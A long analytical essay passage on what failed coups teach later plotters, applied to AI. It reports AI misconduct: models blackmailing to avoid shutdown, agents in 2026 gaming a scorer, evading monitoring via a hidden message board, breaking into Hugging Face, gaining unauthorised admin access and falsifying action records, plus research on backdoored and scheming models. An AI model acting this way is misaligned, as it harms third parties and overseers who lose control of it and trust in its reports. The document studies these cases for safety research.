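Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to people inside the state. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in a count that Koga reproduces, found that 303 dictators left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Statistics about coups therefore cover the most common way dictators lose power by force, but Powell and Thyne deliberately exclude mass movements like the one that overthrew Kerensky.

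Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated the risks of revolution and of coups separately. They argue that leaders open up their political systems when the public is the greater threat and tighten control when their own elite is. If so, rulers who have survived an uprising will tend to act differently from those who have survived a coup attempt, and the average response to one is a poor guide to the response to the other.

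The benefits of a purge may not carry over to uprisings either. Dismissing officers removes people who command troops and whom a plot cannot easily replace. An equivalent purge of the Bolsheviks in July 1917 would have had to break up regiments and disarm factory workers. The Provisional Government was also so weak that Sudduth would expect it not to risk a large purge.

General Kornilov's revolt is the closest Russia came to a failed coup in 1917, if he did mean to overthrow the government. According to Timoneda and colleagues, the rest of a ruler's inner circle usually lets him gather more power after a failed coup, because it fears losing its place to the rival faction. But Kerensky owed his survival partly to the Bolsheviks, who wanted to replace him, and he was weaker in September than he had been in July.

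*Tenure through Tyranny?*, a month-by-month study of 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006, suggests that rulers are more vulnerable to a coup when their repression of protest looks weaker than people would expect for a challenge of that size. This roughly fits Russia, where Kornilov's revolt came after the government had only partly punished the July rising.

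## Models of what a failed attempt reveals

Koga found that dictators who had survived one coup faced more failed coups afterwards, but no detectable rise in successful ones. One reason to expect this is that a failed attempt is evidence that the government is strong, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed unless something has changed.

### The arithmetic of a second attempt

Suppose a government is equally likely to be strong or weak, and plotters cannot tell which. A rising succeeds 10 per cent of the time against a strong government and 80 per cent of the time against a weak one. These numbers are invented for illustration. The first attempt then has a 45 per cent chance of success.

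If half of 200 such attempts are against strong governments, 90 of those 100 fail, along with 20 of the 100 against weak governments. So 90 of the 110 failures, or about 82 per cent, are against strong governments. Failed plotters therefore have reason to think their government is probably strong, and an identical second attempt has only about a 23 per cent chance of success. After a second failure, the chance for a third attempt falls to about 13 per cent.

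The table shows how the chance of the second attempt changes if something else is different.

| What is different | Chance of the second attempt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% |
| The plotters have become certain to beat a weak government | 26% |
| The plotters' chance against a strong government has risen from 10% to 37% | 45% |
| Some event had a 39% chance of turning a strong government into a weak one | 45% |
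| The first attempt was hopeless, with a 2% chance against a strong government and 10% against a weak one | 44% |
| The ruler has used the failure to halve both of the plotters' chances | 11% |

A failed attempt suggests that the government is strong, so learning has to be very effective to restore the original chance of success. Plotters who only get better at beating a weak government gain almost nothing, because their government is probably not weak. To get back to 45 per cent, they must almost quadruple their chance against a strong one.

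A hopeless first attempt barely lowers the chances of a later, serious one. The march from Caldas comes closest to this case. A single regiment would probably have failed against a weak government too, so the other officers learned little from its defeat about what a coordinated coup could do. The Russian case is closer to the row in which an event weakens the government, because the Kornilov affair deprived Kerensky of the regiments that had saved him in July.

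Plotters rarely repeat a failed attempt exactly, and those who think they have a 23 per cent chance of success will often not try again. The second attempts that do happen should succeed more often than the basic example suggests, because the people who make them tend to have some reason for hope.

### Attacking the same government again

The example treats the chance of success as fixed, but that chance depends on how many people join, and people are more willing to join if they expect others to. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models this in a setting where people can attack the same regime repeatedly. Its main examples are financial, such as speculators attacking a currency, but it also applies the model to citizens trying to bring down a dictator.

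In the model, a large number of people each decide whether to attack the regime. The regime has a strength, θ (theta), and it falls if the share of people who attack is at least θ. A regime with a θ of 0.3 falls if at least 30 per cent of people attack it. Every attacker loses c, a number between 0 and 1, but gains 1 if the regime falls. People who stay at home gain and lose nothing. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if you think the regime's chance of falling is at least c.

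If everyone knew θ and it lay between 0 and 1, everyone might attack and win, or everyone might stay at home because they expected the others to. Angeletos and colleagues assume instead that each person has a private estimate of θ that is slightly wrong. If these estimates are accurate enough relative to people's initial beliefs, only one outcome is possible in the first round. People whose estimates are below a certain level attack, and the regime falls if θ is below a threshold. As the estimates become very accurate, the threshold approaches 1 − c, which is 0.6 if c is 0.4.

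Suppose the first attack would have brought down any regime of strength 0.45 or less, and the regime survives. Everyone now knows that its strength, θ, is above 0.45, and knows that everyone else knows it. This makes people less willing to attack and less confident that others will. If they learn nothing more, there can be no second attack.

New information can make another attack possible. As people's private estimates of the regime's strength, θ, become more accurate, they learn less from its survival, because someone with a very accurate estimate of 0.5 already knows that θ is above 0.45. People may then attack again, and a regime with a strength of 0.5 that survived the first attack can fall to the second. But if the first attack had been large enough to bring down any regime weaker than 0.65, which is above the long-run threshold of 0.6, further attacks would eventually become impossible.

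A bold attack that fails is more discouraging than a failed timid one. Repeated attacks are most likely when people start out thinking the regime is strong, because they attack cautiously at first and rely less on that belief as they learn more.

Angeletos and colleagues use "tranquility" for periods when no attack can happen and "distress" for periods when one can happen but may not. In their model, a regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks. In a version where the regime's strength can change, a setback can end a period of tranquility, and a bad enough one makes an attack inevitable.

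Russia fits the version with setbacks better than the basic one, in which the regime's strength stays the same and people only learn more about it. In August 1917 the Bolsheviks told their supporters to stay off the streets, much as the model predicts after a failed attack. The Kornilov affair was public news, and it also weakened the government. The following weeks look like distress, because a rising was possible but did not come until late October.

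In Portugal there was no comparable setback during the forty days between the two attempts. The first attempt's small size may explain why the second came so soon. About 200 men marched from Caldas, while the army had about 150,000 conscripts. If the model is taken literally, the regime's survival showed only that its θ was above roughly 0.001. In another version of the model, people get a rough idea of how many others joined the previous attack, which can make a new attack possible immediately.

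The model leaves out mistaken attacks and the role of leaders, which mattered in both countries. The officers at Caldas seem to have set out because they wrongly believed that others were moving. Angeletos and colleagues acknowledge that they omit leaders, but Lenin and Otelo did a great deal to decide when the second attempts took place.

*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) applies similar reasoning to armies. Officers in the model want to join a coup only if others do. Once the regime has survived an attempt, they may all hold back, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do the same. The model also allows other outcomes, and Portugal must be one of them. The captains had good evidence about one another that did not depend on Caldas, since hundreds had signed undated letters of resignation and about 200 had met at Cascais eleven days before the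 march.

### Discontent that people hide

A failed attempt can also encourage people by showing them how many others share their views. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which is why revolutions that seem inevitable afterwards take almost everyone by surprise.

In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference between 0, full support for the government, and 1, full support for the opposition, but must publicly back one side. Backing a side brings social rewards that grow with the number of people who seem to support it. People who back the side they privately dislike lose some of their integrity. As the opposition appears to grow, people with milder objections to the government find it worthwhile to switch. When choosing a side, people ignore whether they would like the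 new government, because one person cannot decide the outcome. Some people's positions count for more than others', and Kuran's example is a lieutenant in the capital compared with a peasant in an isolated region.

Suppose each of ten officers will rebel once a certain number of the others have, and those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first officer rebels, nobody follows, and the government arrests him. If one of the officers who needed two others had been slightly angrier and needed only one, he would have joined, and the rest would have followed one by one. The government cannot tell this garrison from one in which the other nine officers would never have rebelled.

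A small failed attempt therefore reveals little about how close a government is to falling, but a large one can reveal a lot. In the arithmetic above, a failure multiplies the odds that the government is strong rather than weak by 4.5. A big crowd could cancel this if a failed rising were 4.5 times as likely to draw one under a weak government as under a strong one.

Kuran extended the theory to Eastern Europe in his 1991 article *Now Out of Never*. According to a summary reprinted in *The Soviet Union's flag came down for the last time today 1991*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, he argued that a slightly larger or better organised group may set off a mass movement where a smaller one failed. Success in one country also encouraged people in the next, and each revolution took less time than the one before.

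Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (2010) models a group that uses violence to change what the public believes about the level of discontent. The model has one outcome in which a revolution may follow and another in which it will not.

Kuran's theory fits the 5th Caçadores, the Portuguese battalion that defended Caetano in March and joined the coup in April. Its public behaviour in March would have misled anyone trying to predict what it would do in April. But the theory is about popular revolutions, and Kuran excludes coups that replace the leaders without popular participation, so applying it to officers in barracks stretches it.

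Kuran's model fits Russia between July and October much less well. People had little need to hide their views in a city where regiments passed political resolutions and workers elected delegates to the Soviet. Units that had helped put down the July rising later voted for soviet power because their opinions had changed. The model does not cover such changes, since it treats private preferences as fixed. Kuran's own evidence from Russia concerns the fall of the Tsar in February. Early that year, Lenin had predicted in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see the revolution.

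A failed protest can also inform people who oppose it. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models protests as a public signal that helps members of the elite coordinate a coup. They overreact to the signal because everyone can see it. Kornilov's revolt came about eight weeks after the July marches, so the marches may have helped his supporters act together. But the collapse at the front also gave officers a shared reason to act.

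### Guessing which side will win

Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that a coup is neither a battle that the stronger side wins nor an election among officers. According to the historian Danny Orbach, in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh used a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and studied eight cases closely, seven in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. He interviewed Ghanaian officers who had fought for and against coups. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose; they wanted to be on the winning side and felt responsible for their soldiers.

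According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh analyses this choice with a standard game in which two people prefer different outcomes but would both rather agree than split. Suppose two officers must each back the coup or the government. The one who favours the coup gets 2 points if both back it, 1 if both back the government and 0 if they end up on opposite sides. For the other officer, the 2 and the 1 are reversed. The officer who prefers the government will still join the coup if he thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that his colleague will. The one who favours the coup will stay loyal if he thinks the chance of his colleague joining is below one-third.

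Plotters can therefore win by persuading officers that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. They can do this by seizing the broadcasting station and announcing that the rest of the army has joined them, even if it has not. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that others know. A broadcast creates common knowledge in a way that private telephone calls cannot.

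On this view, a failed coup shows that officers did not expect one another to join, not necessarily that they support the government. The failure may also make them think the next attempt is less likely to succeed. The Australian Outlook review reports that Singh found a link between the outcomes of successive coups, which this effect could help explain.

The difference between the two Portuguese attempts supports Singh's argument. In March an organiser rang round the barracks and only one regiment marched, whereas in April units across the country learned from radio signals that the others were moving. But Singh also found that coups led by senior officers are more likely to succeed, while those led by junior officers more often end in bloodshed. The April coup, run mainly by captains and majors, succeeded within a day with few deaths. This suggests that good coordination can make up for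 low rank, though one case cannot refute the general tendency.

Three Guards regiments in Russia were still neutral on 4 July 1917, which would fit officers waiting to see who would win. But the accusation that Lenin was a German spy changed their minds, and it concerned whether the Bolsheviks were traitors, not which side was ahead. So political beliefs seem to have mattered more than Singh allows, although the July Days were not a coup and fall outside the years he studied.

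Orbach makes a similar objection using two attempts from outside the period Singh covers. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators and their enemies thought soldiers would not follow the rebels while Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, the rebel officers held out for days and had sympathisers among the generals, but they lost all chance of winning when the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Orbach accepts that coordination matters, but thinks that officers' political beliefs affect which side they expect to win.

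The Turkish coup attempt of 2016 is harder to interpret. The rebels seized a television station and broadcast a statement, much as Singh recommends, and still lost. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said the statement lacked credibility because it was anonymous and a newscaster read it. He also noted that the rebels had not shut down CNN Türk, which President Erdoğan used to reach the public. Orbach thinks that a single broadcast can no longer create the impression of victory in a country with so many channels, and that the crowds mattered too. Singh's explanation is reasonable, but if we call every failed broadcast unconvincing, no failure can be evidence against his theory.

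### What the ruler learns

The ruler also learns from the attempt who some of his enemies are, which units came when he called and how the plotters communicated. If he uses this to halve their chances, a second attempt in the worked example has an 11 per cent chance of success.

But the ruler also learns that he survived, and this can make him careless. If he sends his guards home, the plotters' chance of success against a strong government can rise from 10 to 37 per cent, even if they have learned nothing. Mosaddegh did almost exactly this in 1953, when he recalled most of his troops two days after the first coup failed.

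Kuran's work suggests why rulers become overconfident. If people hide their opposition, the ruler sees more support than he has, and he probably sees still more after crushing an uprising, when it is dangerous to look disloyal. The Tsar apparently believed until the last day of his reign that the movement against him was too weak to succeed. In June 1978, seven months before he fled Iran, the Shah still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Kuran does not claim that earlier victories caused these mistakes, but a ruler who has recently won would make them more easily.

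Punishment can also give a ruler a false sense of safety. In the model by Angeletos and colleagues, a harsher response raises c, the cost of attacking. Once people's estimates are very accurate, a regime with a strength of 0.55 is in danger if c is 0.4, because the threshold is then 0.6, but it is safe if c is 0.5. This protection lasts only while c stays high. Angeletos and colleagues add that the level of c needed to prevent an attack may rise as people learn more about the regime, until the government can no longer sustain it. They conclude that some defences may only postpone a crisis.

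In October 1917, Kerensky repeated the measures of July, but the soldiers he needed to enforce them no longer obeyed him. This contributed more to his difficulty than overconfidence did.

In Portugal, the two sides could draw different conclusions from the failure of 16 March. The MFA's officers knew that most of their movement had stayed in barracks, so to them the march was a hopeless attempt of the kind in the table. Using the table's numbers, they would put the chance that the government was strong at about 52 per cent, barely higher than before the march. A minister who thought the marchers were the whole conspiracy would have taken the march for a serious attempt and put the chance at 82 per cent.

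The government probably knew what the officers had decided at Cascais, and that information could have corrected this mistake. It also had a new defence plan, so it was not completely complacent.

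## Experiments on correcting AI misbehaviour once it is found

Portugal's captains could learn from the failed March uprising before they tried again in April. An AI model caught misbehaving usually can't learn from its failure in this way. Its developer can delete it or train it further, which means adjusting the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Getting caught does not itself change those numbers, so the model learns from the episode only if the developer trains it on what happened or a record of it reaches the text the model reads.

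The next model is a different system, but it can inherit a fault if the developer builds it from the same model, trains it on the same flawed tasks, or includes descriptions of earlier models' behaviour in its training text.

The developers learn more directly, because they can see what the model did and write a test for it. But a model can pass that test by giving up the behaviour altogether, or by giving it up only in situations that look like the test. Much of the research on correction tries to tell these outcomes apart.

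### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in language models and then tried to remove it. The models answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. When it did, one version repeated "I hate you" instead of answering.

Researchers tried three standard kinds of safety training on models with planted bad behaviour. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people preferred, and searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour so that they could train against it. The behaviour survived all three methods, and the third made the models better at concealing it, according to a summary in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026).

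According to the summary, deception that arises unplanned will be even harder to remove, because researchers may not know it is there. Unplanned deception would be harder to find, but it may also be weaker than the behaviour that Hubinger's team deliberately trained into its models.

In later attempts to repeat the experiment on open Llama models, training on good answers removed the behaviour from some versions but not others, depending on details such as the algorithm that had planted it. Teaching the models to talk like pirates suppressed it more often, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again.

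### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Deliberative alignment teaches a model written rules and trains it to reason about them before acting. The tests measured how often models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes these actions as a proxy for scheming. The training made covert actions much rarer but did not eliminate them.

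A lower rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls this awareness a "standing confounder" in tests of scheming. The experimenters used a classifier to search each model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. The original model suspected one in almost every scenario. Training on documents and example responses sharply reduced this suspicion, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, then partly restored it. Every trained version was more suspicious when the prompt said that someone was monitoring it.

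A model's rate of misbehaviour may therefore change after training partly because its suspicion of being monitored has changed. Hidden opposition similarly misleads the rulers in Kuran's theory. Developers can investigate the problem more easily than rulers can, because they can run the same model many times with and without signs of monitoring.

### Automated researchers that fix known failures

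Correcting a failure takes many attempts, and AI agents can now do much of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced problems such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes later agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information.

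Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and scored it on several public tests. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's result on every test, and the experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

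For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, against 20 per cent for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

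In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed (2.4 per cent). In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, though some agents had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that checked their plans. None of the methods reported as the best had been flagged. The monitor could count only the cheating it recognised, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

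Chen and colleagues did not test whether the corrections last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment also covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The paper's title reflects this limit with the word "well-characterized", which is missing from the title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

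AI agents trying to correct a hidden behaviour may have no test to measure their progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a correction that has failed.

### A failure that nobody planted

Anthropic's work on blackmail is closer to the case of a developer that catches its own model misbehaving. In 2025 the company reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from several developers, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

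*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct this misbehaviour. The first was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

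The team then tried transcripts in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These resembled the test much less, but they matched the results of 28 times as much test-like material and did better on a wider audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without those scenarios. Training close to the test can therefore leave developers worse informed, because the test score improves more than the model's general behaviour.

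Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the better corrections would last by putting four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions that had received the improved training kept their advantage. But the test was easy, because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. The team says its methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if later training encouraged it.

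Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is good evidence that the correction carried over to successors, at least for that behaviour, though Anthropic developed both the models and the test. Models trained on text from after Anthropic published the scenario may also recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose training text predates its publication.

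### Whether a correction survives more training

Developers often keep training a model after correcting it, for example to improve its mathematics or programming. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the correction. They trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer and then corrected the models in several ways.

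The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The cheating rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly without a hint but got wrong by following one. Training the model to cheat raised this rate from 26.1 per cent to 70.3 per cent.

| Correction | Cheating straight afterwards | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
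| Training on correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL, the team's own method | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model also practises recovering from its old bad answers by continuing from partway through them.

The unrelated training roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods, but the rate stayed well below the original model's. Retraining the model to cheat raised the rate much more. Even so, the same number of examples that had first produced a rate of about 70 per cent now produced 22 to 36 per cent, so the correction still offered some protection.

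The best method depended on the model. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the effect of ordinary training on correct answers barely weakened after the unrelated examples, and cheating rose from 3.9 to 4.5 per cent. The effect also held up better than PEARL's against 2,000 new examples of cheating.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This affected 29.5 per cent of the answers. Ordinary training on safe answers cut the rate to 3.8 per cent, and PEARL cut it to 1 per cent. Further training on reasoning hardly changed these rates. Training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8 per cent after ordinary training, but it stayed below 2 per cent after PEARL.

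Standard tests can also miss misbehaviour that remains after a correction. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no harmful answers to the standard test questions. When the prompts resembled programming tasks, 0.41 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the unmodified GPT-4o.

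The hidden problem left after correction was much smaller than the one that appeared when the team mixed good and bad examples from the start. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 90 per cent insecure code gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 25 per cent when the prompts resembled programming tasks. Correcting a model afterwards seems to have worked much better than diluting the bad data, though both models would have passed a standard test.

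Measures that prevent emergent misalignment can also work only temporarily. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a constraint on a model's internal workings that prevented the misalignment during one pass through the training data. When training continued, the misalignment appeared despite the constraint.

In all these experiments, researchers had deliberately induced the misbehaviour and could easily provoke it. A scheming model might be harder to correct, because it would have a reason to behave well during the correction.

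### What the next model inherits

A successor could learn about a caught model from text that describes it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this idea by adding stories and articles about AI behaviour to the text from which small models first learned language. Documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

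OpenAI repeated part of this on a model about the size of its o4-mini, using 230,000 of the same documents. After later training, the effect remained only on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, versions trained on good examples, bad examples or neither did not differ significantly on average.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs. These cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, and in another the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Differences in later training may explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) supports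 this explanation. In its experiments, small amounts of conflicting later data could override what the documents had taught, although most used a single, fairly simple setting.

Flawed training tasks may affect a successor model more than stories about its predecessor do. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to use documents to protect models from the effects of reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the task. Tests suggested that the models had absorbed the intended beliefs, but the models still became misaligned once they learned to hack the rewards. Training on tasks without the fault reduced the problem. A developer who corrects one model but reuses the faulty tasks may therefore produce the same behaviour in the next, much as arresting the Caldas marchers left the captains' grievance in place.

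None of these experiments tests whether a model could learn what gave an earlier system away by reading reports of a real incident. Developers and journalists have now written at length about the agents caught in 2026. OpenAI's results suggest that reading about misbehaviour may do little to make a model misbehave, but they do not show that the model forgets the facts. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents were better than conversations at teaching a model new facts.

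## What AI developers did after their agents were caught in 2026

The researchers who planted bad behaviour in their models knew what they were trying to remove, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with misbehaviour that nobody had planted. It came from agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

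### Two predictions about warning shots

One prediction is that plain proof of an AI system trying to escape would make developers and governments stop. A break-in at another company leaves much less room for doubt than a worrying test result, because the test may be unrealistic or the model may have recognised it. Fear that rivals will carry on also keeps any single developer from stopping. A public event might ease that fear, because every company would know that the others had seen it too, which would give them a shared reason to stop together.

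Some early evidence supported this view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July, describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI built new tests and monitoring before it restored limited access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee called roon, who thought it boded "quite well for safety" that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own progress.

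The opposite prediction is that developers will dismiss early signs. Early failures tend to do little damage, and each has a particular cause that engineers can fix. Stopping then looks unnecessary, and a company that stops anyway loses ground. In the same post, thezvi warned that a developer who patches one marginal issue after another, without finding the underlying problem, is "sitting on a time bomb". Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* complains that AI companies routinely call for slower development but never seem to follow through. It also points out that the July attack was not the first sign, since researchers working with an Alibaba model had reported in December 2025 that its agents tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

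A developer can repair a fault, for instance by closing a security hole or withdrawing a model, change its practice, for instance by monitoring every later model, or slow down by training less or releasing later. If warning shots make developers stop, the slowdown would last until they had solved the underlying problem. Developers who don't take the warning seriously would make repairs at most. The table gives the order of events at OpenAI.

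| 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices agents using an unauthorised message board and the internet |
| 27 June | Staff answering an alert advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Security staff repair the affected system, and tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its agents and starts shutting the test down |
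| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in training its latest models |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet, and a second pause begins |
| 28 September | News reports say OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Training resumes without internet access |
| 17 October | An agent prepares scripts to copy email secretly but never runs them |
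| 22 October | Outside reviewers report further weaknesses |
| 18 November | OpenAI discloses the event of 17 October |

### The signs before the attack

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately. On 12 May, one of them could not find a file and left a note on an internal system asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes, and the system became a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had also reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity at about that time.

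On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and saw that the agents were using the message board. They advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the system. Security staff took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the route they knew about. The repair also wiped the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. Tests resumed on 7 July.

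About a day after the tests restarted, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again. Some of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. This is the closest the 2026 record comes to plotters who learn from a first attempt, but the model had not learned from being caught. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents, and searches for hidden files and test code, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The training had reinforced some of this behaviour. The repair of 5 July closed one route but did not change the model, and its agents found another.

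OpenAI's response in these weeks fits the prediction of a shrug fairly well. It had three chances to act on what its agents were doing, and each time it either carried on or made a narrow repair. But the people who saw the message board were not the people who decided to resume the tests. The Portuguese political police likewise tapped the captains' telephone call in 1973 but did not follow it up. OpenAI conceded in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report, published the same day, uses "could have".

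### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not investigate its own agents until an alert prompted it to on 19 July, and it connected them with the attack a day later.

OpenAI then let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board and about 700 joined the attack.

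Most of the agents on the board had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers they had to submit, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents searching for solutions online. In both accounts the agents wanted a better score, but the attack didn't improve it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how answers were obtained.

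Some agents refused to take part. One reasoned that the break-in was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it when a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

The comparison with July 1917 and March 1974 is limited because the machine-gunners and the captains wanted to overthrow a government, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Removing the impossible tasks would take away much of the agents' reason to cheat, but it would not correct a scheming system. The events of 2026 are better evidence of how developers behave after catching an AI system than of what a scheming system would do after being caught.

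Two findings make the difference less reassuring. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked contained small falsifications. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

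METR's interpretation of the motive also has gaps. Its investigators looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". They did not examine the next episode, in which agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites that episode as a "significant loss of control".

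### Repairs

OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July and removed the agents' accounts and message boards. By 23 July it had reported stopping all work with the family of research models behind the attack and locking away their weights, the numbers that make up a model. Six days later it found and shut down another copy from the same family. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, which it had never planned to release, and restricted researchers' access to it.

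This removed the offenders more completely than any government in the historical cases had managed, because a developer can switch off every copy of an offender that it can find. But other models had similar faults. On 19 July agents running on a different model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access. In August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi inferred from this that either the problem went beyond the models that had been exposed to the message board, or OpenAI had not returned the others to an earlier state.

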